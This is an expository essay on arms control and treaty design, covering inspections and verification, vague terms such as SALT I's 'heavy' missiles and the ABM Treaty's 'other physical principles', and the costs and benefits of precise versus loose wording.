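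Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than if it had armed openly without an agreement, while a deal would save both states the cost of an arms race.

A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that, without a deal, the arming state in their model stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, even though its rival already knows that it is arming.

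The model leaves out false alarms, which did the most damage in the repeated game above. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain but would not change the main results.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The limit was zero, so there was little to misread. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons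 work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programs also protected him.

Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found no evidence for a common alternative explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran.

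Coe and Vaynman are less convincing when they argue that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have established whether Iraq still had the weapons. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which found that the weapons were gone. But the group worked after the invasion had toppled Saddam's government, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while he ruled.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Under the Washington and London naval treaties, they capped the size, total tonnage and gun caliber of these ships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another". Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little.

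On land and in the air, a government could turn conscripts into soldiers and airliners into bombers. Inspections could have helped, since both Britain and France thought that Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused because its own stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It wanted to hide this from France as much as from an enemy, because it had guaranteed France against German attack and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the guarantee was worth.

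The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. They broke down in the mid-1930s after politics changed in Germany and Japan, so a checkable limit did not keep governments in an agreement they no longer wanted.

During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited similar weapons in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without visiting them. The missiles had changed too. In the early 1960s the Soviet space program and missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities, but by the end of the decade military missiles sat in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space center. Analysts would therefore have learned more even from the same satellite pictures.

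The INF Treaty limited mobile missiles, which can move at night, so the two sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but later concluded it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. In the second round it proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The resulting inspections were intrusive but temporary, and they had ended before Russia began testing the 9M729.

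Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. Fear of espionage is also hard to separate from a lack of interest in a deal. Soviet leaders came to see inspections as harmless at about the time they came to want an agreement, and wanting one may have influenced how they judged inspections. The interwar evidence is stronger because the same governments, at the same conferences, accepted limits on the weapons they could watch from outside and rejected limits on the rest.

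### Dual-use technology

Two features of a technology help explain why some weapons are harder to limit than others. If the technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a rival has to inspect more closely to detect a breach. If the technology is used across much of a country's armed forces and economy, close inspection exposes more secrets. The table shows how the two features combine.

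| | **Few uses** | **Many uses** |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with satellite monitoring, and later with inspections | Warships, combat aircraft, armored vehicles: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones: almost no limits |

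A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders have to inspect the plant to know how it is being used. Because nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's military, such as its tanks. Non-nuclear states were therefore willing to accept international inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

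Limits are hardest to verify on technologies that have many uses and no clear line between civilian and military versions. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 and in the early and late 1980s, but failed to reach agreement each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but could not devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspection might have helped, but by then satellites supported so many military and commercial activities that the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

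The timing suggests that bad relations do not fully explain the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress, and they signed the INF Treaty in 1987, during another failed attempt to limit those weapons. Still, a government that wanted to keep its military options in space had good reason to emphasize the difficulty of verification.

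A technology can also move between cells of the table. In the 1960s satellites were few and specialized, and American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it very hard to hide nuclear weapons in orbit. The two states banned such weapons in 1967 without providing for satellite inspections. A decade later they could not have relied on the same approach for a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

### Better sensors and better spies

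Better sensors can help states check compliance, but Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that they can also make the problem worse, because the same instruments collect military intelligence. Sensors that work from outside a country's borders do help. Small commercial satellites now photograph much of the world frequently and cheaply, and signing a treaty does not expose anything more to them. Their pictures are also easier to publish than those from secret satellites, so a state can show evidence of a violation without revealing how its intelligence services work. Protecting that information was one of the American difficulties over the 9M729.

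Sensors inside a rival's territory raise a different problem. The monitoring state must be able to limit what an instrument collects and prove to the host that the limit is real, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot control what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution and field of view is easier for the host to accept. A drone is harder because it can change course, and its owner would have to reveal how its software works to prove that it won't. Even piloted flights on known routes caused disputes. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, one of its complaints was that Russian observation flights had gathered intelligence on American infrastructure.

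Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall, although it can search satellite images for missiles far faster than people can. A host government used to know roughly what it needed to hide. If its rival can use AI to combine thousands of details that are harmless on their own, the host can no longer tell which ones will help reveal a secret. The rival will not want to reveal its algorithms to reassure the host, and may be unable to explain them fully. AI may also help a cheating government fake images or disguise equipment. A forgery that takes a few days to expose could conceal a troop deployment or a missile test.

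This is a forecast, since Vaynman had no AI-monitored treaty to examine. The AI systems of 2021 made elementary mistakes, such as misreading a street sign with a few stickers on it. Later systems are much more capable, which makes the worry about inference from scraps of information more serious, because they can draw the same conclusions from less information.

### Limiting what a rival can see

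When negotiators cannot easily check the thing they most care about, they often limit something more visible instead. In SALT I, the superpowers feared each other's warheads but limited missile launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile without breaking the agreement. The Geneva Protocol likewise banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, because soldiers know when an enemy has gassed them, while their government may never find a hidden stockpile.

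The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also concentrated on sites that Iran could safely open to inspectors. Inspectors had extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to disguise. Coe and Vaynman note that the agreement provided no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the high explosives needed for a bomb. Critics considered this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to the bases would have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have rejected any agreement that required it.

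The INF negotiators also used a visible substitute. As a 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service report explains, the treaty banned every launcher of a type that a party had used or tested to launch a forbidden missile. An observer who spotted one did not have to know what was in its tube. This worked for the missiles that both sides had listed and agreed to destroy, but it did not settle the argument over the 9M729. To decide whether its launcher was of a forbidden type, the parties first had to know the missile's range, the hidden fact in dispute. A ban on ground-launched cruise missiles of any range would have been much easier to check, but both armies would have lost short-range missiles that they were entitled to keep.

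A rule about launchers can also cover more than its drafters want. The American HIMARS is a truck-mounted launcher for short-range rockets and missiles. In October 2021, after the treaty had ended, the United States tested a new HIMARS missile beyond the missile's original design maximum of 499 kilometers. Russia later argued that the test would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal under the old treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. A rule banning only launchers loaded with long-range missiles would have matched the danger more closely, but an observer would again have had to know what was inside the tube.

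## How do vague terms come to mean different things in different states?

The United States and Russia disagreed about how far the 9M729 missile could fly, but they agreed on what 500 kilometers meant. When a term is vague, two governments can study the same photographs and test records and still disagree about whether either has broken a commitment.

Disagreement over a term's meaning often begins during the negotiations. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, argues that only simple bargains, such as a sale by one state to another, rest on real agreement. His title comes from the international lawyer Philip Allott, who used the phrase to describe treaties in general. Negotiators who cannot agree on a definition can leave it out and sign anyway, and each delegation can then keep the interpretation it wanted.

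Each government interprets a vague term to suit the weapons or policies it already plans. It builds that interpretation into programs, budgets and sometimes statutes, and the officials who run them gain an interest in keeping it. If no court can overrule either government, both interpretations persist. Governments do not always diverge in this way, but a phrase such as "human control" of weapons leaves them plenty of room to do so.

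### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

In Article II of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that covered offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to convert launchers for "light" or older intercontinental missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. The negotiators knew that they had left both "light" and "heavy" undefined.

According to a State Department report reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the United States wanted to limit the largest Soviet missiles, the SS-9 and its successors. It also wanted a numerical definition that would keep the successors of a smaller missile, the SS-11, from growing much bigger. The Soviet delegation maintained throughout the negotiations that the agreement did not need a common definition.

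On May 26, 1972, the day of the signing, the American delegation stated for the record that it would count as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree. A government can use a unilateral statement like this to warn the other side how it will read the text, but the statement does not bind the other side. The American definition was also vague, because the delegation did not say how much greater the volume had to be.

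The same negotiators could be more exact when both sides wanted it. They had agreed not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of missile silos, and on the day of the signing the American ambassador, Gerard Smith, stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, confirmed it. But Smith's statement did not settle whether a builder could increase both the width and the depth of a silo. Increasing each by 15 percent would add about 52 percent to its volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52).

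The Soviet Union then replaced SS-11s with a larger missile, the SS-19. In early 1975 the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private US–Soviet body that dealt with questions about the SALT agreements. According to the State Department, the SS-19's size was not a violation, and the United States raised the matter to stress how important it considered the distinction between light and heavy missiles. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, however, says that the SS-19 belonged in the heavy category and that its deployment was an "obvious circumvention" of Article II. These judgments are compatible, because the Soviet Union defeated the Americans' purpose without violating any wording that both sides had accepted.

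The commission put the question aside because the SALT II negotiators had taken it up. In November 1975 an American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still listed the definition of a heavy missile as unresolved. The two sides agreed on a definition in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in 1979. They based it on launch-weight (what the whole missile weighs at takeoff) and throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can deliver), and fitted it to the missiles they already had, so the SS-19 counted as light. They also promised to build no missile heavier than the heaviest they had already deployed.

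The Soviet government probably understood what the Americans wanted in 1972. A missile that entered service within about three years must have been well along in design when the Soviet delegation refused the definition. The plan for a bigger missile probably led to the vague wording, rather than the reverse. If the Americans had insisted on a number, they might have had no agreement on the point.

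### "Other physical principles" in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the superpowers signed on the same day, limited defenses against long-range missiles. Its drafters were precise about the equipment of 1972, down to the power of individual radars. They had more trouble with equipment that nobody had invented. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* and *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) contain the provisions that later caused the trouble:

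- Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- In Article V, each side promised not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.
- In Agreed Statement D, the two sides covered future systems that used "other physical principles" and could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. Specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

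Suppose a country wants to test a laser in space that could destroy missiles. On one reading, Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system by what it does, and the word "currently" shows that the list of parts may grow. The laser is then an ABM component, and Article V forbids the test. On the other reading, Article II covers only the three kinds of equipment it lists. The laser then falls under Agreed Statement D alone, which restricts deployment but allows development and testing. American officials called the first reading "narrow" and the second "broad." "Restrictive" and "permissive" are clearer labels, because the treaty forbids less on the broad reading.

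Until October 1985, the American government had given Congress and American allies the restrictive reading of the treaty. By then it already had the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's research program on missile defense. On October 6, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty authorized testing and development involving "new physical concepts" and ruled out only deployment. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that officials had found the new interpretation while exploring the treaty and the negotiating record "for the boundaries of our SDI research program."

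Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, considered both readings the day after the broadcast in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* and called the legal issue ambiguous. The record showed that in 1972 the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment.

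Nitze also saw a danger in reading one sentence of the treaty by itself. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The accusation relied on the intent of the treaty as a whole, while the Soviet defense relied on the literal words of another agreed statement, which allowed large radars for tracking objects in space. If the United States set the treaty's general intent aside to test lasers, it would find it harder to invoke that intent against the radar.

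*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) gives the main textual argument for the permissive reading, which is that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future technologies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Agreed Statement D still has a function under the restrictive reading. As Nitze described that reading, a country could develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land. Agreed Statement D would then bar it from deploying the laser until the two sides had agreed on limits.

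Arguments from the treaty's purpose did not settle the question either. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, some of the treaty's American creators and supporters hoped for disarmament, others for a stable balance and others for military advantage. They could therefore easily disagree about what its purpose implied for lasers.

The new reading met immediate opposition. The Soviet Union said that carrying out the American program would violate the treaty, and Gerard Smith complained that the interpretation would gut it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. Many European allies also objected. Reagan compromised in his directive of October 11, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985). He called the permissive reading "fully justified" and wrote that earlier American claims had reflected hopes more than anything the Soviet Union had agreed to, but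 he kept the program within the restrictive reading for the time being.

The permissive reading nevertheless became established in the Pentagon, where officials began to call it the "legally correct interpretation," or LCI. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that a space test called Delta 181 had originally been designed as an interception but had been redesigned to miss. The Pentagon argued that it had to adopt the permissive reading at once to keep an early deployment possible. According to a White House paper published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan had ordered quarterly reports on the costs of the restrictive reading, but none had arrived. When even the permissive reading did not clearly allow one design, some officials proposed an interpretation "broader than the broad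 interpretation," according to another document from the Office of the Historian.

Congress and the allies, however, favored the restrictive reading, which they had heard for years, and Nitze thought the program needed their support. So the two readings were in dispute within Washington as well as between Washington and Moscow.

The Soviet position had also moved. According to an account by Hank Cooper, an American official, in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Soviet negotiators were arguing by March 1987 that the treaty prohibited every system outside the definition in Article II, and that Agreed Statement D could not authorize new ones. If Cooper's account is fair, the two governments had roughly reversed their positions since 1972, when the Americans had wanted strict controls on future systems and the Soviet Union had resisted. The text was the same, but the Americans now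 had a program that the Soviet Union wanted to stop.

Some specialists thought a more exact definition could settle the matter. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had also worked on the treaty, agree that the real issue was what counted as a "component." Nitze described an approach from the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov that would set separate thresholds for different kinds of laser. A laser below its threshold would not count as a component. The treaty already separated large radars from small ones in a similar way, by power multiplied by antenna area.

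In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 261*, Reagan told his negotiators to refuse any constraint on research, development and testing "beyond those established by the treaty." The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what the ABM Treaty had established, so the instruction committed the negotiators to the American reading. By 1987 a clear definition would have removed an option that the unclear text still seemed to offer the United States.

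No outside body could decide between the readings. The treaty gave the Standing Consultative Commission authority to "consider questions" about compliance, but the commission's two delegations answered to their own governments. The United States corrected its own reading in July 1993, when the Clinton administration returned to the restrictive one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

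A related ambiguity remained after that decision. The treaty restricted defenses against strategic missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and the boundary between them was unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how the United States and Russia later partly resolved this through negotiation. The treaty would not limit systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometers per second, provided neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometers. For systems with faster interceptors, which were harder to agree on, the two countries banned space basing and tests against the same targets, but otherwise left each country to decide for itself whether a system complied.

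### Patent exceptions that governments wrote into law

A court does not always settle what a vague term means, because governments may prefer not to ask for a ruling. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, ranks high on obligation, precision and third-party delegation in the table of eight combinations, but some of its exceptions are very loosely worded. Under Article 8, members may need "appropriate measures" to prevent patent owners from abusing their rights. Under Article 30, they may make limited exceptions that do not "unreasonably conflict" with the normal use of a patent. The negotiators defined none of these terms, because rich and poor countries wanted different things from the agreement.

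The terms mattered most for compulsory licenses, which let a government or a local company use a patent without the owner's permission. Argentina and Brazil both changed their patent laws in 1996 to allow these licenses, but they defined abuse differently. Argentine lawmakers concentrated on anti-competitive practices, while Brazilian lawmakers went further and treated failure to exploit a patented invention as a possible abuse of economic power. Each country had turned a vague phrase in the treaty into a specific legal ground that officials and companies could act on.

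The United States brought complaints against both countries at the World Trade Organization in 2000. All three governments settled before the judges ruled. A ruling would have given "abuse" or "appropriate" a definite meaning, and the losing side would have had to accept it in every later case. At Doha in 2001, the members declared that TRIPS should not prevent them from protecting public health, but did not define the disputed terms.

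Need and politics at home influenced how governments used the exceptions. HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 a year in early 2001, and only about one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had access to them. Between 2000 and 2012, democracies where fewer patients could get the drugs tended to be quicker to make public interest a legal ground for compulsory licensing. Countries that depended more on foreign companies for the drugs tended to be quicker to allow such licenses for patents that owners were not using locally.

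These are correlations in the timing of legislation. Some parliaments pass laws faster than others, and a statute may include a ground for issuing licenses that officials never use. Still, the pattern fits the idea that governments interpret vague terms with their own voters and industries in mind. A government can do this openly and in good faith when thousands of its citizens need a medicine.

### Firm and flexible terms in the Paris Principles

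These cases cannot show how much the wording mattered, because negotiators tend to use loose language for the duties that governments least want to carry out. A government that neglects a loosely worded duty might have neglected it even if the wording had been precise. The SS-19 is a good example.

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) sought an agreement whose difficult parts governments had almost no chance to weaken. They chose the Paris Principles, a set of recommendations for national human rights institutions, the public bodies that advise governments on human rights and sometimes investigate abuses. A handful of practitioners wrote the principles in a couple of days in 1991, with very little information. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the entire text in a non-binding resolution in 1993. The drafters had written that an institution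 "shall" have some powers and "may" have others, and governments had not bargained over which verb applied to each power.

Linos and Pegram used the institutions' charters to collect data on 22 such provisions in 107 countries. They report in Good Authority that a strong recommendation raised the probability that a country would adopt a provision from 55 percent to 74 percent. With a weak recommendation, the probability stayed the same or fell. The power to advise on legislation, which is firmly worded in the principles, appears in 63 percent of institutions set up before the principles and 79 percent of those set up afterward. Institutions might have improved over those years for other reasons, so Linos and Pegram also used statistical models with fixed effects, which remove stable differences between the units compared, and reached similar results.

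Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely. Authoritarian states ignored the flexible ones or did less about them than they otherwise would have. Some of these governments wanted credit for having a human rights institution and gave it no more power than the text required. Linos and Pegram conclude that describing a task in flexible terms may achieve no more than leaving it out.

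The wording of the Paris Principles entered domestic politics in Chile, whose national human rights institution is one of the few in Latin America that cannot hear complaints from individuals. The minister who introduced the legislation defended the omission by pointing out that, under the Principles, this power was "not indispensable." He was right about the text, since the drafters had written only that an institution "may" have it.

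The unusual drafting helps a good deal with the problem of controversial subjects, because governments did not choose the verbs through bargaining. It may not solve the problem completely, because the verbs were not chosen at random. The practitioners may have written "shall" for the powers they thought most important or most likely to spread, and governments may have shared their opinion.

A more serious difficulty is that "may" is not vague. "May be authorized to hear complaints" describes a fairly definite power and makes it optional. Meanwhile, one of the firm provisions calls for a mandate as broad as possible, which is a very imprecise duty. In the vocabulary of legalization, "shall" and "may" differ in the strength of the commitment at least as much as in its precision. Linos and Pegram count vagueness, options and caveats all as flexible language, so their result does not isolate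 the effect of vagueness.

The finding applies only partly to rivals. A government that wants to do the minimum can look for it in any text, on human rights or missiles. SALT I looks similar, since the superpowers froze the number of launchers in firm terms and kept competing in missile size and warheads, where the terms were loose or absent. The figure of 19 percentage points does not carry over, because no country becomes less safe when another country's human rights institution cannot hear complaints, and so nobody has a reason to retaliate or to hide anything from inspectors. Rivals are more tempted to exploit loose wording but also face a greater risk that the other side will respond, and the evidence from the Paris Principles cannot show which effect is larger.

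### Honest mistakes and undemanding treaties

When a rival interprets a vague term in its own favor, how much a government should worry depends on why the rival chose that interpretation. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally intend to keep their treaties, and that ambiguous language is one of the largely innocent reasons they sometimes appear to break them. On this view, talking usually works better than punishment.

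The record of the Standing Consultative Commission includes a dispute over a vague term in SALT I. The United States and the Soviet Union had each promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded the other's satellites. From 1973, American crews placed prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos while they worked on them, with between four and twelve in place at any time. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters kept off the weather. Because of the word "deliberate", whether the shelters broke the agreement depended on the Americans' motive, which satellite photographs could not show.

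In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, but the Soviet side said they still hindered its satellites. That same year the Americans spotted a large net over a Soviet test silo and made much the same complaint. The Soviet Union answered that the provisions did not apply, but later removed the net. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and in SALT II the two sides agreed not to cover silos with shelters that impeded verification. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that confidentiality had helped the commission solve problems by allowing its members to be fairly candid.

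Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. This gives reason to doubt that a good compliance record is strong evidence of how states would behave in harder cases. Vague terms make this problem worse. States cannot clearly breach a duty that nobody can define, so loose wording can improve a treaty's compliance record while reducing what the treaty achieves.

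The SS-19 illustrates their point. According to the Federation of American Scientists page on the ABM Treaty, whenever the United States raised a question in the commission, the Soviet activity either stopped or turned out to have a reassuring explanation. Neither happened with the SS-19, but the State Department could still list it as "not a violation" because Article II prohibited so little.

Both accounts can be right about different disputes. The governments lost little by giving up the shelters and the net, and each could do so without admitting that the other had been correct. The SS-19 was a major weapons program, and discussion in the commission did not persuade the Soviet Union to abandon it. When a rival interprets a term in a way that suits it, a government therefore learns something from how much the rival would lose by changing that interpretation. If the rival would lose little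 but still refuses after a private explanation, an honest misunderstanding becomes harder to believe.

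## What does precision cost, and when does looser wording hold?

The loose wording on "heavy" missiles in SALT I caused a dispute, but it also let the two superpowers sign. Exact terms take time to negotiate, may keep some governments from joining, and can become outdated as weapons change.

### When a rule repays its drafting

The standard account of these costs is Kaplow's 1992 article on rules and standards. Kaplow argues that rules cost more to create because somebody has to decide in advance which conduct to forbid. Standards cost more to use because people have to interpret them each time they plan to act, and a court has to interpret them again when it judges what those people did.

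Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to one case, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, which gives *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that negotiators need 100 weeks of staff work to write a rule and 10 to write a standard. Officials then need one week per case to apply the rule and four to apply the standard. The rule takes less work overall once more than 30 cases arise. If there are five kinds of case and each needs its own rule, drafting takes 500 weeks, and the rules take less work only from the 164th case on. Rules therefore save work when cases are frequent and alike. Counting the reentry vehicles on New START missiles was a frequent and uniform task, whereas the question of whether a space laser is a missile defense might come up once in the life of a treaty,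 or never.

People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires than when they must guess how a court will later decide. But a rule written in advance tends to allow some harmful conduct and prohibit some harmless conduct. The Hague declaration of 1899 did not cover chlorine released from cylinders, and the INF Treaty's rule about launchers might have prohibited the HIMARS.

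Kaplow was writing about legal systems with courts, and the calculation changes for rivals that have no court. When two governments each apply a standard for themselves, *s* also includes the risk of punishing an honest rival by mistake. If that raises *s* from four weeks to ten, the rule in the example has the lower total after only 10 cases. A standard also gives each government a reason to exaggerate how much a strict reading would hurt it, since only it knows the true figure.

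But *R* also rises, because a treaty needs the consent of every state that joins, while a legislature can pass a rule over the objections of the people it will bind. Each side also bargains harder over an exact term because it knows the term may bind it for decades.

### Why governments settle for softer law

Political scientists call an agreement soft if it is weak in obligation, precision or third-party delegation. They usually give four reasons why governments choose soft agreements even when they want to cooperate.

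The most obvious drawback of precise wording is the bargaining it requires. Governments spent more than twenty years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which runs to over 200 pages, while the Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words.

Governments also dislike giving up control over their own affairs, but this is a better argument against courts than against exact wording. An exact term can protect a state's freedom by limiting what others can demand of it. The United States wanted tight definitions at the International Criminal Court for that reason.

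Uncertainty is a third reason for loose wording. A government that does not know how a commitment will turn out may prefer to start with a loose one and learn from experience. But uncertainty can also favor detail, since a cautious government may want to specify what happens in each contingency, including when the parties will renegotiate. The case for loose wording is stronger when a government cannot even estimate the odds of the possible outcomes. It may then prefer to leave gaps in an agreement even if filling them would take no effort.

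Finally, soft terms help states that want different things to compromise. The compromise may matter more than anyone intended. For example, American negotiators and the American public underestimated the long-term importance of the nonbinding Helsinki Final Act.

Soft agreements do not always help states reach harder ones. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other.

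### Do vague terms bring in more members?

Finnemore and Toope suggested that detailed rules could deter governments from joining an agreement. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) used a model of environmental treaties to predict when this would happen.

Each country in the model chooses a level of effort, *p*, to cut pollution. The effort costs ½*cp*², so each extra unit costs more than the last. A unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth *b* to every country. A country that considers only its own benefit chooses *p* = *b*/*c*. If *n* countries took account of the benefits to one another, each would choose *nb*/*c*. With ten countries and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, each country's effort would be 10 instead of 1.

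The negotiators choose how precise to make the treaty, on a scale from *a* = 0 (completely vague) to *a* = 1. Precision works through embarrassment, because others can see a government fall short of a clear commitment but not of an unclear one. A member with average institutional capacity, meaning that its policies cut pollution about as well as expected, then chooses

*p* = (1 − *γ*)(*b*/*c*) + *γ*(*nb*/*c*), where *γ* = *ar* / (1 + *ar*)

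and *r* is the weight the government puts on its reputation abroad compared with its policy at home. Under a completely vague treaty it does what it would have done anyway. If *r* is 1, even the most precise treaty moves it only halfway to full cooperation, to an effort of 5.5. Exact wording has little effect on a government that does not mind being seen to fall short.

If the same country joins, the other nine members have to do more. Its gain from their extra effort grows in proportion to *γ*, while its net loss from its own extra effort grows with the square of *γ*. At *a* = 0.25 the gain is 1.8 and the loss is 1.62, so it joins. At *a* = 1 the gain is 4.5 and the loss is about 10.1, so it stays out.

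Countries differ in institutional capacity, and each knows only its own. Kassab and Zaki find that vaguer wording attracts more members when most of the negotiating countries have low capacity, or when capacities are spread evenly from low to high. When most have high capacity, or nearly so, more precise wording attracts more members, because each expects the others to join and wants to hold them to a higher standard.

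Kassab and Zaki examined ratification of five agreements on ozone and climate between 1980 and 2018, scoring each agreement's precision on six criteria. They found that countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, contrary to the usual worry that precision discourages ratification. This result deserves little weight because five agreements are very few and the study counted an agreement toward a country's vagueness score only if that country had ratified it. The score therefore depends on the ratification decisions it is supposed to explain.

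Larger studies reviewed by Kassab and Zaki support the worry that precision deters states from joining. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties and found that precise obligations reduced the number of members, while precise provisions on monitoring and enforcement made no difference. Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi (2016) studied the ratification choices of 160 countries on 220 agreements and also found that harder treaties attracted fewer ratifications.

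An agreement between two nuclear rivals needs only those two states to join. A rival may sign a loosely worded agreement when it would refuse an exact one, but it will probably do less under the looser wording.

### A ceiling that became a standard size

An exact limit can also redirect a competition without ending it. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but they did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

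Most cruisers built during the First World War were about half the size the limit allowed, with 6-inch guns. Britain had a few new ones of nearly 10,000 tons, and the limit was high enough to allow them. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers at or close to the limit, because few admirals wanted to send a smaller ship against one built to the limit. Designers saved weight to stay under it, and many of the early ships had thin armor.

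A 1927 conference in Geneva broke down largely because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. In London in 1930, they and Japan capped the number of heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and defined a heavy cruiser as one with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then designed the Mogami class, with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches. The United States responded with the Brooklyn class, which displaced about 10,000 tons and carried fifteen 6-inch guns. After leaving the treaties, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones.

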